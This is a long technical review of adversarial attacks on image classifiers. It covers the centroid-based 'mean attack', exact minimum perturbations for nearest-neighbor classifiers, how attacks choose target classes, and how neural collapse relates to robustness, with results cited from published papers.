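*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) tested whether adversarial perturbations contain information that helps a network classify new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 training images toward another class, relabeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. To a person, the images looked unchanged, so the new labels looked wrong. If the perturbations had exploited only noise that the first network had overfitted, the new network should have done no better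 than chance (10%).

The network trained on the relabelled images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the new labels were random. When all images of a class received the same wrong label, it still reached 43.7%, even though the visible content of the training images now pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary training gave 95.3%. Ilyas and colleagues present these results as evidence against the overfitting explanation. They acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes, since Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful.

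In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had already reached a similar conclusion by studying directions in image space. For each class, they found points on the network's boundary and measured how sharply the boundary curves there in every direction. They averaged the results over many images to find the directions to which the network is most sensitive, then removed all other directions from the images. A relatively small number of sensitive directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, and accuracy on training and test images was nearly the same. The two accuracies diverged only when they added directions to which the network was less sensitive, and therefore less vulnerable, which is the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin's conjecture predicts.

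Neither group compared the boundaries of deep networks with the mean-difference direction, so these experiments don't show how far the boundaries tilt from it. Jetley and colleagues' findings are still relevant to whether centroids can reveal the sensitive directions. A single direction often works for most images, because adding a given pattern changes a given class's score in much the same way whatever else the image contains. That would help an attacker who wants to reuse one direction for a whole class.

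However, the network usually responds to the pattern in the same way whether an attacker adds or subtracts it. In one CIFAR-10 example, a pattern of "stray gashes" turns a bird into a frog with either sign. Jetley and colleagues attribute this to contrast reversal in natural images, where a bird may be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. If a pattern occurs equally often with both signs, it cancels out of the class mean and is absent from the mean-difference direction. Networks trained on MNIST may be an exception because the digits always have the same contrast with the background, so centroids probably look more useful on MNIST than they would on photographs.

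In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) relate boundary normals to individual training images. They study classifiers whose scores near each training image change only along the direction of that image's vector of pixel values. They prove that this alignment makes a locally linear classifier as robust as possible at the training images, given a limit on its constant terms. In their experiments, the alignment was weaker when they trained with more data augmentation (altered copies of the training images).

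In a perfectly aligned network, the shortest path from a training image to the locally estimated boundary scales all the image's pixel values up or down by the same factor, regardless of where the other class means lie. This theory's "centroids" are parameters of regions in the network's input space, not class averages, so the theory does not support using class means.

### Centroid directions on adversarially trained models

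Adversarial training should reduce the tilt, because a classifier that depends on low-variance directions does badly under attack. Ilyas and colleagues work this out for two Gaussian classes and ℓ2 perturbations. In a slightly simplified version of the training problem, the classifier still learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ falls as the training budget grows. The formula increases the variance in every direction, by the largest factor where the variance was smallest. Σ_r is therefore rounder than Σ, which turns the boundary's normal back toward the mean-difference direction.

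In the example with two measurements, λ = 10 corresponds to training perturbations with a root-mean-square length of about 0.29. The formula then gives these values:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation angle | 79° | 35° |
| Shortest path from a class mean | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Path along the mean-difference direction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error rate on unaltered inputs | 7.9% | 13.9% |

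The centroid path is now only 1.2 times as long as the shortest path because adversarial training removed a much shorter one. The centroid path itself is no shorter than before, so in this example it is no more useful to an attacker with a fixed budget, but it gives a researcher a much better estimate of the minimum distance.

Ilyas and colleagues also prove that, for a given Σ, the smallest possible cosine of the deviation angle is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Adversarial training lowers κ and so raises this minimum. The two-measurement example reaches the minimum for its Σ, where κ = 100 and the cosine is 0.198. The theorem doesn't give the angle for a particular pair of classes, and it applies to Gaussian data rather than to deep networks.

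Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, observed the same effect in small neural networks trained on two-dimensional Gaussian classes. The standard network's boundary tilted toward the low-variance direction, and stronger adversarial training removed more of the tilt. For networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, they used a generative model to estimate how far adversarial examples lie from realistic images. The distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks, and they conjecture that a reduced tilt may be the reason.

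Other studies of image networks compare gradients with input images or boundary normals rather than class means. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found that the gradient of the predicted class's score aligns more closely with the input image as networks become more robust. The trend was clear on ImageNet but leveled off on MNIST. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), adversarial training brought gradients closer to the normals of nearby decision boundaries. That makes gradients a better guide to the boundary, but it does not bring the boundary's normal closer to the mean-difference direction.

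In the experiment closest to this question, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) added a term to the training loss that is lower when the gradient of each class score points from the input toward that class's mean. A nearest-centroid classifier has gradients that point exactly this way if each class score is the negative squared distance from the input to the class mean. The training used no adversarial examples. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack budgets were 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

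| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients toward class means | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients toward one arbitrary image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Training the network so that its gradients pointed toward class means made it far more robust, as expected from the deviation angle. But using an arbitrary training image from each class as the target worked about as well, so the target does not have to be an average. The effect also varied with the architecture. A vision transformer, another type of image network, reached only 13.73% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack when trained toward class means.

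Ganz and colleagues did not try centroid directions as an attack, and none of these studies measured the angle between an adversarially trained network's boundary normals and the differences between its class means. Centroid directions may plausibly come closer to the shortest path to the decision boundary on such networks, but these studies did not test this. A researcher could do so by running a strong minimum-norm attack on standard and adversarially trained networks, then computing the angle between each perturbation and the corresponding mean-difference direction.

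## Choosing another class and walking straight toward its mean

In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed the mean attack, which moves an input straight toward the nearest mean of another class, as a baseline for stronger methods. Most tests of it used nearest-neighbor classifiers. For some of these, an algorithm can find the closest misclassified input exactly, so we know how much farther the mean attack moves the input than necessary.

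### The mean attack step by step

To attack an image x, the attacker does the following:

1. Average the training images of each class, pixel by pixel.
2. Measure the distance from x to the mean of every wrong class. The class with the nearest mean, μ, becomes the target class.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest c between 0 and 1 for which the classifier mislabels (1 − c)x + cμ.

At c = 0 this mixture is the original image, and at c = 1 it is the class mean. The change has length c‖μ − x‖, so the smallest successful c gives the shortest change along this line.

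The attack requires labeled data to compute the class means, and it requires the model's predicted label for each mixture it tests. It doesn't use gradients, so it works on any classifier. Every mixture is a valid image because each pixel is a weighted average of two values between 0 and 1, and so stays in that range. Moving along the mean-difference direction can push pixels outside it.

The binary search tests the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. If the label there is still correct, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Sitawarin and Wagner used five such steps, which narrow c to an interval of width 1/32. If the class mean is 10 away from the image, the reported distance may therefore be up to 0.31 too long. Five more steps would reduce that to 0.01 but would require five more queries.

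This procedure assumes that the classifier mislabels the far end of the path, which may not be true. A class mean is a blurry average that resembles no single training image, so the classifier might give it the same label as x. The search can then miss an error elsewhere on the path.

Binary search also assumes that the label changes only once. Suppose the classifier mislabels the mixture for c between 0.3 and 0.4, labels it correctly between 0.4 and 0.6, and mislabels it again above 0.6. The search tests 0.5 and finds a correct label, so it discards the lower half, which contains the closer error. After five steps it returns 0.625, about twice the true minimum of 0.3 on this line.

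*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also uses bisection, on top of an existing attack, to estimate the smallest successful perturbation. Bisection is safer over the perturbation budget than along one line, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so there is only one threshold to find. The estimate is still approximate, because the attack may miss an error that exists within the budget.

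### Results on nearest-neighbor classifiers

Sitawarin and Wagner attacked two classifiers on MNIST. The first was a k-nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the k closest training images. The second was deep k-nearest neighbors, a proposed defense that looks for neighbors in the features of every layer of a neural network and combines the votes, with k = 75.

They compared the mean attack with two others. The "naive attack" walks toward the average of a small group of images from one wrong class. The group starts with the wrong-class image nearest to the input and grows until it has about k/2 members. The gradient attack replaces the vote, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. It then adjusts the input to bring selected images of the target class close enough to count in the vote.

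| Attack | Accuracy, plain version | Mean ℓ2 change | Accuracy, deep version | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | – | 98.83% | – |
| Mean attack | 5.89% | 8.61 | 13.13% | 4.41 |
| Naive attack | 78.34% | 8.60 | – | – |
| Gradient attack, ℓ2 | 9.89% | 6.57 | 0% | 2.16 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 | 85.14% | 5.28 | 17.44% | 3.48 |

The mean attack fooled the plain classifier more often than any other attack, but it needed large changes to the images. Sitawarin and Wagner observed that the resulting images look more like the target class to people. This is unsurprising, since the attack blends in the average image of that class. Some of its successes may therefore not be adversarial examples, because the true label may have changed too.

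The gradient attack also targets the class with the nearest mean, so it differs from the mean attack mainly in how it moves after choosing a target. On the deep version, the mean attack's straight path was about twice as long as the gradient attack's path, and the mean attack succeeded less often. The averages include only successful attacks, so they don't all cover the same digits. For the naive attack, they cover only the roughly 18% of correctly classified digits that it flipped.

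The deep classifier also outputs a credibility score, which depends on how well the neighbors agree with the predicted label. The score averaged 0.66 on unaltered digits and 0.02 on the mean attack's images, so a defender could easily flag most of the latter. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed the gradient attack an ℓ2 change of about 3.4, less than the mean attack used, its images scored 0.38 on average.

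### Comparison with the true minimum

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the naive attack is not optimal for k = 1, even if it tries a straight line toward every wrong-class training image. Sitawarin and Wagner believed that it was. Each training image has a region of points that are closer to it than to any other training image. The nearest point of such a region is usually not on the line to its training image, for the same reason that the shortest path to a bisecting hyperplane does not usually lead toward the other centroid.

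Wang and colleagues found the true minimum by solving a separate problem for each wrong-class training image b:

minimize ‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − b‖ ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖ for every training image a of the correct class

The smallest solution over all b is the minimum-norm adversarial example. Each problem is a quadratic program solvable in polynomial time. For each input, MNIST has about 54,000 wrong-class images, but simple distance bounds ruled out almost all of them, leaving an average of 2.53 problems to solve per input.

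They then ran the mean attack and several others on 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, tuning every attack to succeed on every image. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distances for k = 1.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total time, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.49 | 1.13 | 178 s |
| Quadratic program for the nearest wrong-class image only | 1.53 | 1.14 | 44 s |
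| Gradient attack on a smoothed classifier | 1.62 | 1.26 | 164 s |
| Straight line toward a nearby wrong-class image | 1.85 | 1.45 | 145 s |
| Mean attack | 4.56 | 4.18 | 41 s |

The mean attack's path was 3.1 times the minimum length on MNIST and 3.7 times on Fashion-MNIST. The mean attack was the fastest method, but solving a single quadratic program took only three seconds longer and came within 3% of the minimum. The smoothed classifier in the third row, from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), counts the label of every training image, with a weight that decreases exponentially with squared distance.

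Walking toward individual images loses much of its advantage as k grows. In a second experiment, on the digits 0 and 8, the straight walk toward nearby wrong-class images went from 2.89 at k = 1 to 4.17 at k = 9, where it headed for the average of five of them. The mean attack barely changed, from 5.28 to 5.18, because the class mean is computed from the whole class and the attack therefore follows the same path whatever k is.

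These figures also cast some doubt on the average of 8.61 that Sitawarin and Wagner reported for the mean attack on the plain classifier. That average is almost twice what Wang and colleagues measured with k = 1. The error from the coarse binary search is too small to explain the gap, and raising k as far as 9 made little difference in the second experiment. Comparing attacks within each paper is safer than comparing distances across papers.

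### Guaranteed distances

Nearest-neighbor classifiers also allow simple lower bounds on the size of the change needed to alter the label. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, proved one for k = 1. If the nearest training image of the correct class is at distance d₀ and the nearest of any other class is at d₁, no change smaller than (d₁ − d₀)/2 can alter the label. This is because moving the input by r changes each distance by at most r, and so shrinks the gap between them by at most 2r.

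*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends this to classifiers that learn their own measure of distance. If the learned distance can change by at most κ for each unit of movement, the guaranteed radius becomes (d₁ − d₀)/(2κ).

Wang and colleagues have a tighter bound that uses the same formula as the distance r to a bisecting hyperplane, with individual images in place of centroids:

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖)

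For each wrong-class image b, the method measures the distance from the input to the hyperplane midway between b and each correct-class image a. It keeps the largest of these distances, because the input has to cross all of those hyperplanes to reach b's region. The bound is the smallest result over all b. For example, if the input is 5 away from a and 7 away from b, and a and b are 8 apart, the formula gives 1.5, while half the difference between 7 and 5 is only 1. On MNIST, the bound averaged 1.37, close to the exact 1.49.

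For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the distance from an input to the hyperplane between two class means does not determine where the vote changes, since one unusual training image of another class may lie right beside the input.

### Later attacks on nearest-neighbor classifiers

For k above 1, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) divides the input space into regions in which the set of k nearest neighbors stays the same. There is one possible region for every choice of k training images, so 2,000 images and k = 5 give up to 265 trillion regions. An approximate version of the method therefore checks only some nearby regions. In *AdvKnn*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead trained a differentiable substitute for the classifier. They said that earlier attacks either needed large changes or didn't work for large k.

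Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their own gradient attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. The new version also pushes the image away from nearby examples of the correct class, regularly updates which training images it uses as the input moves, and restarts the search from several nearby wrong-class images. It targets the wrong class whose few nearest images have the smallest average distance to the input, instead of using class means to pick the target.

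They tested the attack on the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. At k = 1, it found an average change of 2.75 in about five minutes, compared with 3.43 for their earlier attack. The region-based method found the exact minimum, 2.48, but took 30 hours. At k = 5, the new attack found a smaller change than the approximate region-based method, 3.09 compared with 3.25, and that method took 44 hours. Against the deep classifier, the new attack lowered the average change from 1.99 to 1.75. With only two digits in the first comparison, there was only one wrong class to choose, so the whole improvement there came from a better search.

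An attack can also work without a target class. The attack in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) searches outward from the input, region by region in order of distance, until it reaches one with any wrong label. With unlimited time, it finds the closest adversarial example. In practice the search had to be approximate, but it still had the lowest average distance on all seven datasets at k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them at k = 7. Its average improvement over the next-best attack fell from 11% at k = 3 to 4% at k = 7, and it sometimes took ten times as long. It did best where the classes overlap, because a small region with a wrong label may lie close to the input, and other attacks easily miss it.

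### Which classes attacks reach

A neural network has no list of regions to search in order, so a targeted attack on one has to choose a class. The choice can strongly affect the result. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that it is easier to make a model label a cat as a dog than as an airplane, and found that random targets made its results fluctuate. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) criticizes a defense whose developers had tested it only against random targets, which is a weaker test than an attack that accepts any error.

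Besides the easiest wrong class, Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random one and for the hardest.

Centroids can predict the easiest class only if attacks tend to end up in classes with nearby centroids. *MadNet* (Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv, 2019) measured the distances between the feature centroids of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, then counted the labels that images received after Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack. The truck centroid was closest to the automobile centroid, and altered trucks were often labelled automobiles. Dogs were likewise closest to cats and were often labelled cats.

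Rozenberg and colleagues caution that distance gives only partial information about the class an attack will reach. They show the two sets of results side by side but don't calculate a correlation, so it is unclear how often the nearest centroid would have been the right guess. They also compare whole classes, whereas the mean attack chooses a target for each image separately. Their centroids are averages of features, while the mean attack uses averages of pixels, and the two may rank the classes differently.

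Their theory suggests why distance alone isn't enough to predict how easy a class is to reach. To a first approximation, crossing a gap of size η in feature space takes a pixel change of at least η/‖J‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A class with a distant centroid may therefore be easy to reach if small pixel changes move the features far in that direction.

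In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) tested how the choice of target class affects an attack that transfers from one model to another. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a network pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's ten classes, so it targeted ImageNet classes. For each image, the attacker ranked these classes by the scores of a pretrained ImageNet network, picked the class at a given rank, and altered the image to raise that class's score. The altered images fooled the victim more often when the target was a likely class than an unlikely one.

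That result supports choosing a class that is already close to the input, but Abdelkader and colleagues measured closeness by the network's scores, not by distance to centroids. A separate attack of theirs does use feature centroids in its loss. They suggest that the features easiest to disturb in one network are also easiest to disturb in another, even when the two were trained on different data.

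### Ranking by scores and trying every class

AutoAttack, the usual set of attacks for comparing defenses, ranks classes by the model's scores instead of by centroids and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Its targeted loss, given in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is the correct class's score minus the target's, divided by another difference between scores. Because of the division, multiplying all the model's scores by a constant does not weaken the attack.

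Targeting classes one at a time is worth the extra computation. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with a single search whose loss always targets the wrong class that currently scores highest. Targeting classes separately raised the success rate on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 49.13% to 51.36%, and on CIFAR-100 from 74.55% to 76.52%. The single search may switch away from a class that would eventually have produced an error.

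Trying most of those classes is unnecessary. Gao and colleagues ranked the wrong classes by predicted probability, targeted only the first few, one at a time from the most probable, and stopped at the first success. This cut computing time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100. Their complete attack was about as successful as AutoAttack and took 3% of the time.

Scores have the same weakness as distances to centroids, however. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a high score doesn't make a class easy to reach if the score responds only slowly to changes in the image. They take the 100 highest-scoring classes and divide each one's score gap by the norm of the difference between its gradient and that of the predicted class:

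(score of predicted class − score of class j) / ‖gradient of predicted class − gradient of class j‖

They then attack the nine classes with the smallest ratios. For a linear classifier, this ratio is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class j.

Suppose a nearest-centroid classifier gives each class the score −½‖x − μ_k‖². Ranking the wrong classes by score then gives the same order as ranking them by the distance from the input to their centroids. The ratio used by Melamed and colleagues becomes r, the distance to the bisecting hyperplane. Dividing by the gradient difference therefore corrects the shortcut's bias toward classes whose centroids lie close to the centroid of the input's own class.

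On real networks the correction changed few results. Melamed and colleagues compared their method with AutoAttack on five robust ImageNet models and four robust CIFAR-100 models. It succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points on ImageNet (three of 5,000 images) and 0.07 on CIFAR-100 (seven of 10,000). In two of the extra ImageNet successes, the target class ranked only 18th and 52nd by score. The larger gain was in speed. The new method was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet because good targets made AutoAttack's other component attacks unnecessary.

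A poor ranking matters less when an attack tries nine classes, because the easiest class only has to be among them. The mean attack tries only one class, so it depends much more on its first choice. Sitawarin and Wagner said in 2019 that other ways of choosing the class might well work better and that they had not explored them in depth. Neither they nor the later papers compared ranking by centroids with ranking by scores on the same images.

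An attacker can avoid choosing a class by trying every wrong one, but the computation this takes depends on the attack. A gradient attack that runs 100 iterations per class, each with one forward and one backward pass, needs 1,800 passes for nine wrong classes and 199,800 for all 999 on ImageNet. The mean attack takes so little computation that it can easily try every class on a small dataset. With five queries for each of the nine class means, it needs 45 queries for a CIFAR-10 image.

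On ImageNet the same approach would take 4,995 queries, but most of them are avoidable. Once the attacker has found an error at some distance, one query at that distance along the line to each remaining mean shows whether that class could give a closer error. The attacker needs a new binary search only if the model mislabels that point. This shortcut again assumes that the label changes only once along each line. It also finds only the best of the straight paths toward class means, which on MNIST may still be several times as long as the true minimum.

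## Why a network's last-layer features gather around class means

The pixels of dog photographs scatter widely around their average, but the last-layer features scatter much less once a network has learned to recognize dogs. The network's score for class k is h · w_k + b_k, where h is the feature vector and w_k and b_k are the class's weight vector and constant. Training lowers the loss by raising the correct score above the others, so it pushes the features of all dog images in much the same direction, however different their pixels are. Differences in pose don't lower the loss, and much of that variation is gone by the last layer.

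A class mean therefore summarizes a class better in feature space than in pixel space. But the means can guide a search only if they also indicate where the decision boundary lies, and tight clusters alone do not guarantee that.

### Nearest centers built from the weights

The last layer usually ends in softmax, a function that turns the class scores into probabilities without changing their order. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) proved that such a classifier has one center per class, derived from the weights, and assigns each feature vector to the nearest center.

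The proof takes a few lines. The constants b_k can be left out, because an extra feature that always equals 1 does the same job. Add one vector v to every weight vector, giving z_k = w_k + v. Every score changes by the same amount, h · v, so the highest score stays the highest. Now choose v so that all the z_k have the same length, and expand the squared distance from h to each of them:

‖h − z_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h · z_k + ‖z_k‖²

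The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the class with the highest score is the one whose center z_k is nearest.

A suitable v has to satisfy one equation for each class l other than the first:

2(w_1 − w_l) · v = ‖w_l‖² − ‖w_1‖²

Hess and colleagues require at least C − 1 features for C classes, so a network with 512 features has too few for ImageNet's thousand classes. The differences w_1 − w_l must also be linearly independent to guarantee a solution. If three different weight vectors lie on one line, for example, no point is equally far from all three, so no v exists.

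These centers need not be the averages of the training features. The theorem holds even for random weights, so it does not determine where the features of any class lie. Suppose a network has two features and the weight vectors w_A = (3, 0) and w_B = (0, 1). Choosing v = (0, 4) gives the centers (3, 4) and (0, 5), both of length 5. Choosing v = (−1, 1) gives (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which produce the same labels. Now suppose the training features average (10, 1) for class A and (1, 10) for class B. An input with features (4, 6) has scores of 12 for A and 6 for B, so the network labels it A, but it is closer to the mean of class B (distance 5) than to the mean of class A (distance 7.8).

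Many networks set negative features to zero, and Hess and colleagues note that a center with negative coordinates may then have no features near it.

For any v, the difference between two centers is w_j − w_i, which is normal to the boundary between the two classes in feature space. A white-box attacker can compute it from the weights. The difference between two class means has the same direction only if training has aligned the means with the weights.

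### Neural collapse

Long training often produces this alignment. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training images correctly. The loss keeps falling, and the last layer approaches a simple arrangement that they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

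- The features of each class's training images shrink toward their class mean.
- The class means become equally far from the global mean μ_G, the average over all classes, and spread out at equal angles. The cosine between any two of them, measured from μ_G, approaches −1/(C − 1). This is 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten.
- Each weight vector w_k becomes proportional to μ_k − μ_G.
- The network's label becomes that of the nearest class mean.

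Neural collapse makes the weight-based centers agree with the class means. If we measure features from μ_G and the constants b_k favor no class, the weight vectors have equal length. We can then set v = 0 and use the weight vectors as the centers. Because these centers have equal length, multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change which one is nearest, and the right factor makes them equal to the class means.

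Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the last layer is optimal for the features it receives, either under squared loss or as a maximum-margin classifier. Under squared loss, the optimal layer multiplies the class means by an inverse covariance matrix, which is the kind of operation that tilts boundaries in pixel space. After collapse, the only remaining variance is between the evenly spaced means, and it is equal in every direction that separates them. The multiplication therefore changes only the length of the weight vectors, so the deviation angle in feature space is zero.

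One explanation for the collapse comes from a simplified model in which the network can place each image anywhere in feature space. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) summarizes a series of proofs that, in this model, the collapsed arrangement is the only global minimum of the loss with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Papyan and colleagues also showed that equal spacing, which Pang and colleagues found most robust, is best for telling classes apart under slight Gaussian noise.

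The evidence came from 480 networks of three architectures, trained on seven image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. As training went on, the label a network gave a test image increasingly often matched the class whose mean was nearest to the image's features.

When class means are evenly spaced, the nearest-centroid shortcut no longer favors some target classes over others. But an input whose features lie exactly on its own class mean is then equally far from all the other means, so these distances no longer help to choose a target. Rozenberg and colleagues found unequal distances between feature centroids in their CIFAR-10 network, which suggests that it had not reached this point.

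### How training affects the collapse

Many networks stop well short of full collapse. The usual measure of collapse is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means. This ratio is zero when collapse is complete, and Rupa's criterion for most networks is a ratio below 0.01. In a test with cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for all 600 epochs (passes through the training data), although training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10. Rupa's main experiments therefore switch to squared loss after 200 epochs to cause collapse.

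The choice of optimizer also affects how closely features gather around class means. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out about 3,900 training runs and found that networks needed weight decay to approach collapse. The effect depended on whether the optimizer added the decay to the gradient or shrank the weights in a separate step. The table shows final values for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, where lower values mean stronger collapse.

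| Optimizer | Weight decay | Spread within classes | Mismatch between weights and class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | in the gradient | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | separate step | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Adam | in the gradient | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | separate step | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Even with AdamW, the spread within classes fell by 97% from its initial value, so the features gathered around their class means. But the mismatch between weights and class means fell by only 45%, so the difference between two feature means is probably a poorer guide to the boundary in these networks than in those trained with Adam.

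Standard training may also be too short for features to collapse onto their class means. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread of features in a ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and in BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps.

### Features of new images

An attacker usually starts from an image outside the training set, whose features may lie far from any class mean. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In every case, test features remained much more spread out than training features. They argue that test features could not always collapse onto the correct class means, because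 a network trained on only ten images would then classify perfectly. When they used more training images, the test features became less spread out and the training features more so.

Researchers who study neural collapse said in an AIhub interview, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), that they see it on test data, but at a much slower rate. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, concludes that collapse on test data depends on the dataset.

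In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) help explain the delay. They prove that the difference in spread between training images and new images shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images per class. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to fit the training data doesn't depend on the weight decay strength λ, while the time for the features to gather grows as 1/λ. With weak decay, the features may therefore gather long after the network has fitted the training set.

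In one experiment, a small network trained on MNIST with AdamW started with its initial weights multiplied by eight to make it generalize late. The last-layer features of unseen digits gathered around their class means at about the time that test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted the training data. After 100,000 steps, the network still got 12% of test digits wrong.

### Attacked inputs jump to another class mean

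Papyan and colleagues thought that neural collapse made networks more robust. They ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each combination of dataset and architecture. The attack needed larger perturbations at the end of training than when training error first reached zero. The median increase was about 2.5% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined how attacks affect collapsed features. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, then attacked the training images. Ten steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images' features no longer clustered by true label. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the clusters.

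They then grouped the attacked images by the wrong label the network gave them and averaged the features of each group. Measured from the global mean of the clean images, each average pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the wrong class. Su and colleagues call the angle between the two very small, citing 0.2 radians (11.4°), compared with 96.4° between two clean class means. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the clean means are 90.6° apart.

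The attack moved features from the neighborhood of one class mean to that of another, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". It had no target class and only increased the loss for the correct label, so the features could have ended up between clusters. This leaping makes the layer a natural target for an attack, and Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) target it in *FG-UAP*.

However, the angles describe only averages and do not measure distance. The averages of the attacked groups had quite different lengths. Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that moved every class to the next one on the list. All of these attacks succeeded, and the new averages were again spread at equal angles, but the individual features did not gather tightly around them. An attacked image's features may therefore point toward the wrong class's mean and still lie some way from it.

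Features also collapsed in adversarially trained networks. These networks classified all the training images correctly, both clean and attacked, and the features of both sets gathered around the same class means, though less tightly for the attacked images. The nearest-mean rule was therefore robust on the training images. This robustness did not carry over to test images, where accuracy under attack was below 40% and the attacked features did not cluster this way. Clean test features collapsed even less than in standard networks.

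Collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. TRADES, another robust training method, adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities. Networks trained with it also fitted the training data, but their collapse measures stayed about ten times as high as those of adversarially trained networks.

In standard networks, the class means of early layers were more reliable under attack than those of the last layer. A nearest-mean classifier built from early-layer features labeled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, including test images. The attacks targeted the full network, though, so an attack aimed at the early-layer classifier might well do better.

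### Why well-separated means do not imply robustness

Rozenberg and colleagues' theory implies that a tiny change in pixels may move an image between class means that lie far apart in feature space. The network's Lipschitz constant, L, limits how far the features can move. It is the largest factor by which the network stretches the distance between two inputs. If φ(x) is the feature vector of x, then ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for any perturbation δ.

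Hess and colleagues use this to bound the change needed to switch an input from class i to class j:

‖δ‖ ≥ ( ‖z_j − z_i‖ − ‖φ(x) − z_i‖ − ‖φ(x + δ) − z_j‖ ) / L

This is because a path from z_i to z_j that passes through the original features and then the altered ones is at least as long as the straight line between the centers. The step from the original to the altered features has length at most L‖δ‖. The argument works for any two points, so class means can replace the weight-based centers.

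Suppose two class means are 10 apart, and an input's features start 1 away from one mean and end 1 away from the other. The features must have moved at least 8. If the feature map's Lipschitz constant L is 2, the input must have changed by at least 4. If L is 1,000, we can conclude only that the input changed by at least 0.008.

The measures of neural collapse do not determine L. Doubling every feature doubles L and the distance between the class means, but leaves the labels and the ratio of the variances unchanged. Collapse also describes only the features of the training images, while an attack searches the space around those images.

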